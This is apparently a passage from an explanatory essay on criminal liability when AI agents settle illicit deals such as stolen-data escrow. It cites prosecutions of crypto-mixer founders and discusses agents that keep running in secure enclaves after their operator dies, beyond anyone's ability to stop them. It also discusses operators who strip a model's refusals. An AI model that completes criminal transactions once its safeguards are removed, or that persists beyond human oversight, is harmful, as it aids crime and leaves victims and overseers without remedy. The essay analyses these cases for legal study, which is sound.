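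In the stolen data case, a court could look at whether the operator rewarded the agent for completing as many deals as possible, whether the agent had flagged the records as stolen in its logs, and whether the operator had removed the model's refusals. Evidence that the operator removed the refusals would be the most damaging. The other evidence is more ambiguous, because lawful businesses also want to complete deals, and a flag in the log doesn't prove that the operator read it. Mukherjee and Chang test their method on cases such as car crashes, biased hiring and price-fixing. The method would probably need more support from other evidence in a criminal trial, where the standard of proof is higher.

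Krook would go further and change the offences. Users would be strictly liable for commonly known risks of their agents, so prosecutors wouldn't have to prove intent. One model is the English law on dangerous animals, under which a keeper can be liable for an animal that escapes. Knowingly bypassing a model's safeguards would be a separate crime. For developers, Krook borrows an Australian idea of inferring a company's state of mind from its policies and systems, and adds strict liability for society-wide harm.

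These changes would catch some operators who now claim ignorance, but also honest ones. A lawful escrow service that two traders deceived could be found guilty because it is well known that criminals lie to AI agents. Krook acknowledges that a ban on bypassing safeguards could burden researchers who do it to test models. The ban would also not cover an operator whose open-weight model never refused in the first place.

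### How far writing code has led to prison

Two prosecutions over privacy software are the best guide to the protocol author's risk. Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts that mixes users' payments to hide who paid whom. In August 2025, a New York jury convicted its co-founder Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business. Prosecutors said the business had moved more than $1 billion in criminal proceeds. But the jurors couldn't agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions, according to The Record's *Tornado Cash cofounder dodges money laundering conviction, found guilty of lesser charge*.

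The conviction looked vulnerable from the start. Storm and his lawyers said they would appeal, and the journalist David Z. Morris reported that the judge saw many possibilities for doing so. Changes in Justice Department policy had also affected the charge. That same month Matthew Galeotti, then running the department's criminal division, said that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime."

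The founders of Samourai Wallet, another mixing service, pleaded guilty. The IRS's *Founders of Samourai Wallet cryptocurrency mixing service sentenced* (2025) reports that Keonne Rodriguez was sentenced to five years in prison and William Lonergan Hill to four for running a service that handled more than $237 million in criminal proceeds. They also forfeited more than $6.3 million in fees, according to The Record's *Samourai Wallet crypto mixer founders sentenced*.

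Prosecutors in both cases said that the defendants, three men in all, ran businesses and knew that criminals were using them. Neither case involved someone who published code and had no further role. The programmer in the stolen data case, who earns nothing from the contract and never deals with its users, is in a much safer position. That would change if the programmer also ran a website where traders opened escrow deals, took a share of each deal, and answered complaints about stolen records that never arrived. Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025) advises developers and operators of mixers and exchanges to find out whether they need a licence. The Storm verdict weakens the escrow operator's argument that a contract, not the operator, held the money, because Tornado Cash's contracts held its users' money too.

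According to Basis Desk's *Smart Contracts, Privacy Tools and Sanctions Law Explained* (2026), a US appeals court decided in a separate ruling that a smart contract nobody can change isn't property that the government can sanction. An administrator who can change an escrow contract can fix a bug or recover money after a wrong verdict, but that power also makes the contract look like something the administrator controls. A cautious author might therefore give up that power, leaving the traders with no remedy.

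No statute or official guidance from 2026 appears to settle who is legally responsible when an AI agent pays for a crime. The stablecoin rules that US agencies proposed in April apply to issuers, regardless of who controls the wallet. Prosecutors would therefore have to use existing offences, which Galeotti thought apply to both old and new tools.

### An agent with no living operator

An agent could keep running after its operator dies, inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), with keys that nobody else has and fees that pay for its server. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes such agents. Responsibility for them spreads across model providers, chip makers, computing networks and token holders, none of whom can see inside the agents or stop them. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) is openly speculative about agents that outlive their owners, but it cites a live experiment,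 Spore.fun, in which agents already hold their own wallets and pay for their own computing.

JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a lawyer's commentary, describes a 1986 thought experiment by the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen. He imagined a company that replaced its workers with machines and then bought back all its own shares, and he argued that nothing in corporate law prevented this. The commentary draws on his work to advise judging an arrangement by where control actually lies rather than by its paperwork.

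Even if an agent supposedly belongs to nobody, someone may still collect part of the fees, update the program or advertise it on a forum. An heir who discovers the agent and keeps taking the money, knowing where it comes from, looks much like an ordinary operator. And because an attestation doesn't show who physically controls the machine, a living operator could pretend to be dead.

Throwing away the keys wouldn't clear a living operator either. Saunders was guilty although the apple had left his hands, and someone who builds an agent to settle criminal deals can similarly be liable for deals they can no longer stop. The gap is narrower. There may be nobody to convict of running the service if the operator has died, cannot be identified, or meant the agent for lawful work and lost control of it before it drifted into crime.

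### What the law can still reach

The government can still try to seize the money by bringing a civil forfeiture case against the funds themselves, which doesn't require a living defendant. If the buyer's $1,000 is in a stablecoin, the issuer can freeze it and reissue it to a government wallet. If it is in ether and only the agent has the key, a court can declare it government property, but no person can transfer it.

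Somebody also owns the machine the agent runs on. American authorities seized Samourai's servers with Iceland's help, and a court could order a hosting company to switch off the agent even if the company had done nothing wrong. But such an order works only where the court has power over the host, and *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* describes networks that sell computing to anyone, including a smart contract, without requiring an account.

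Prosecutors can't punish an agent, but they may be able to bankrupt it, because it has to pay for computing wherever it runs. At the $0.192 an hour that Jin and colleagues paid for their TEE server, an agent would need about $1,680 a year, or 168 fees of $10, not counting any charge for the model. If an issuer froze the agent's savings and it had $100 of prepaid computing left, it would shut down in about three weeks unless it could earn money in another currency.

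The traders are still alive, and their guilt is the clearest. Police would have to find them through their payments, their devices or the places where they advertised, because there is no operator to question and the agent's records are sealed inside a TEE. The shop, at least, has good reason to report the theft.
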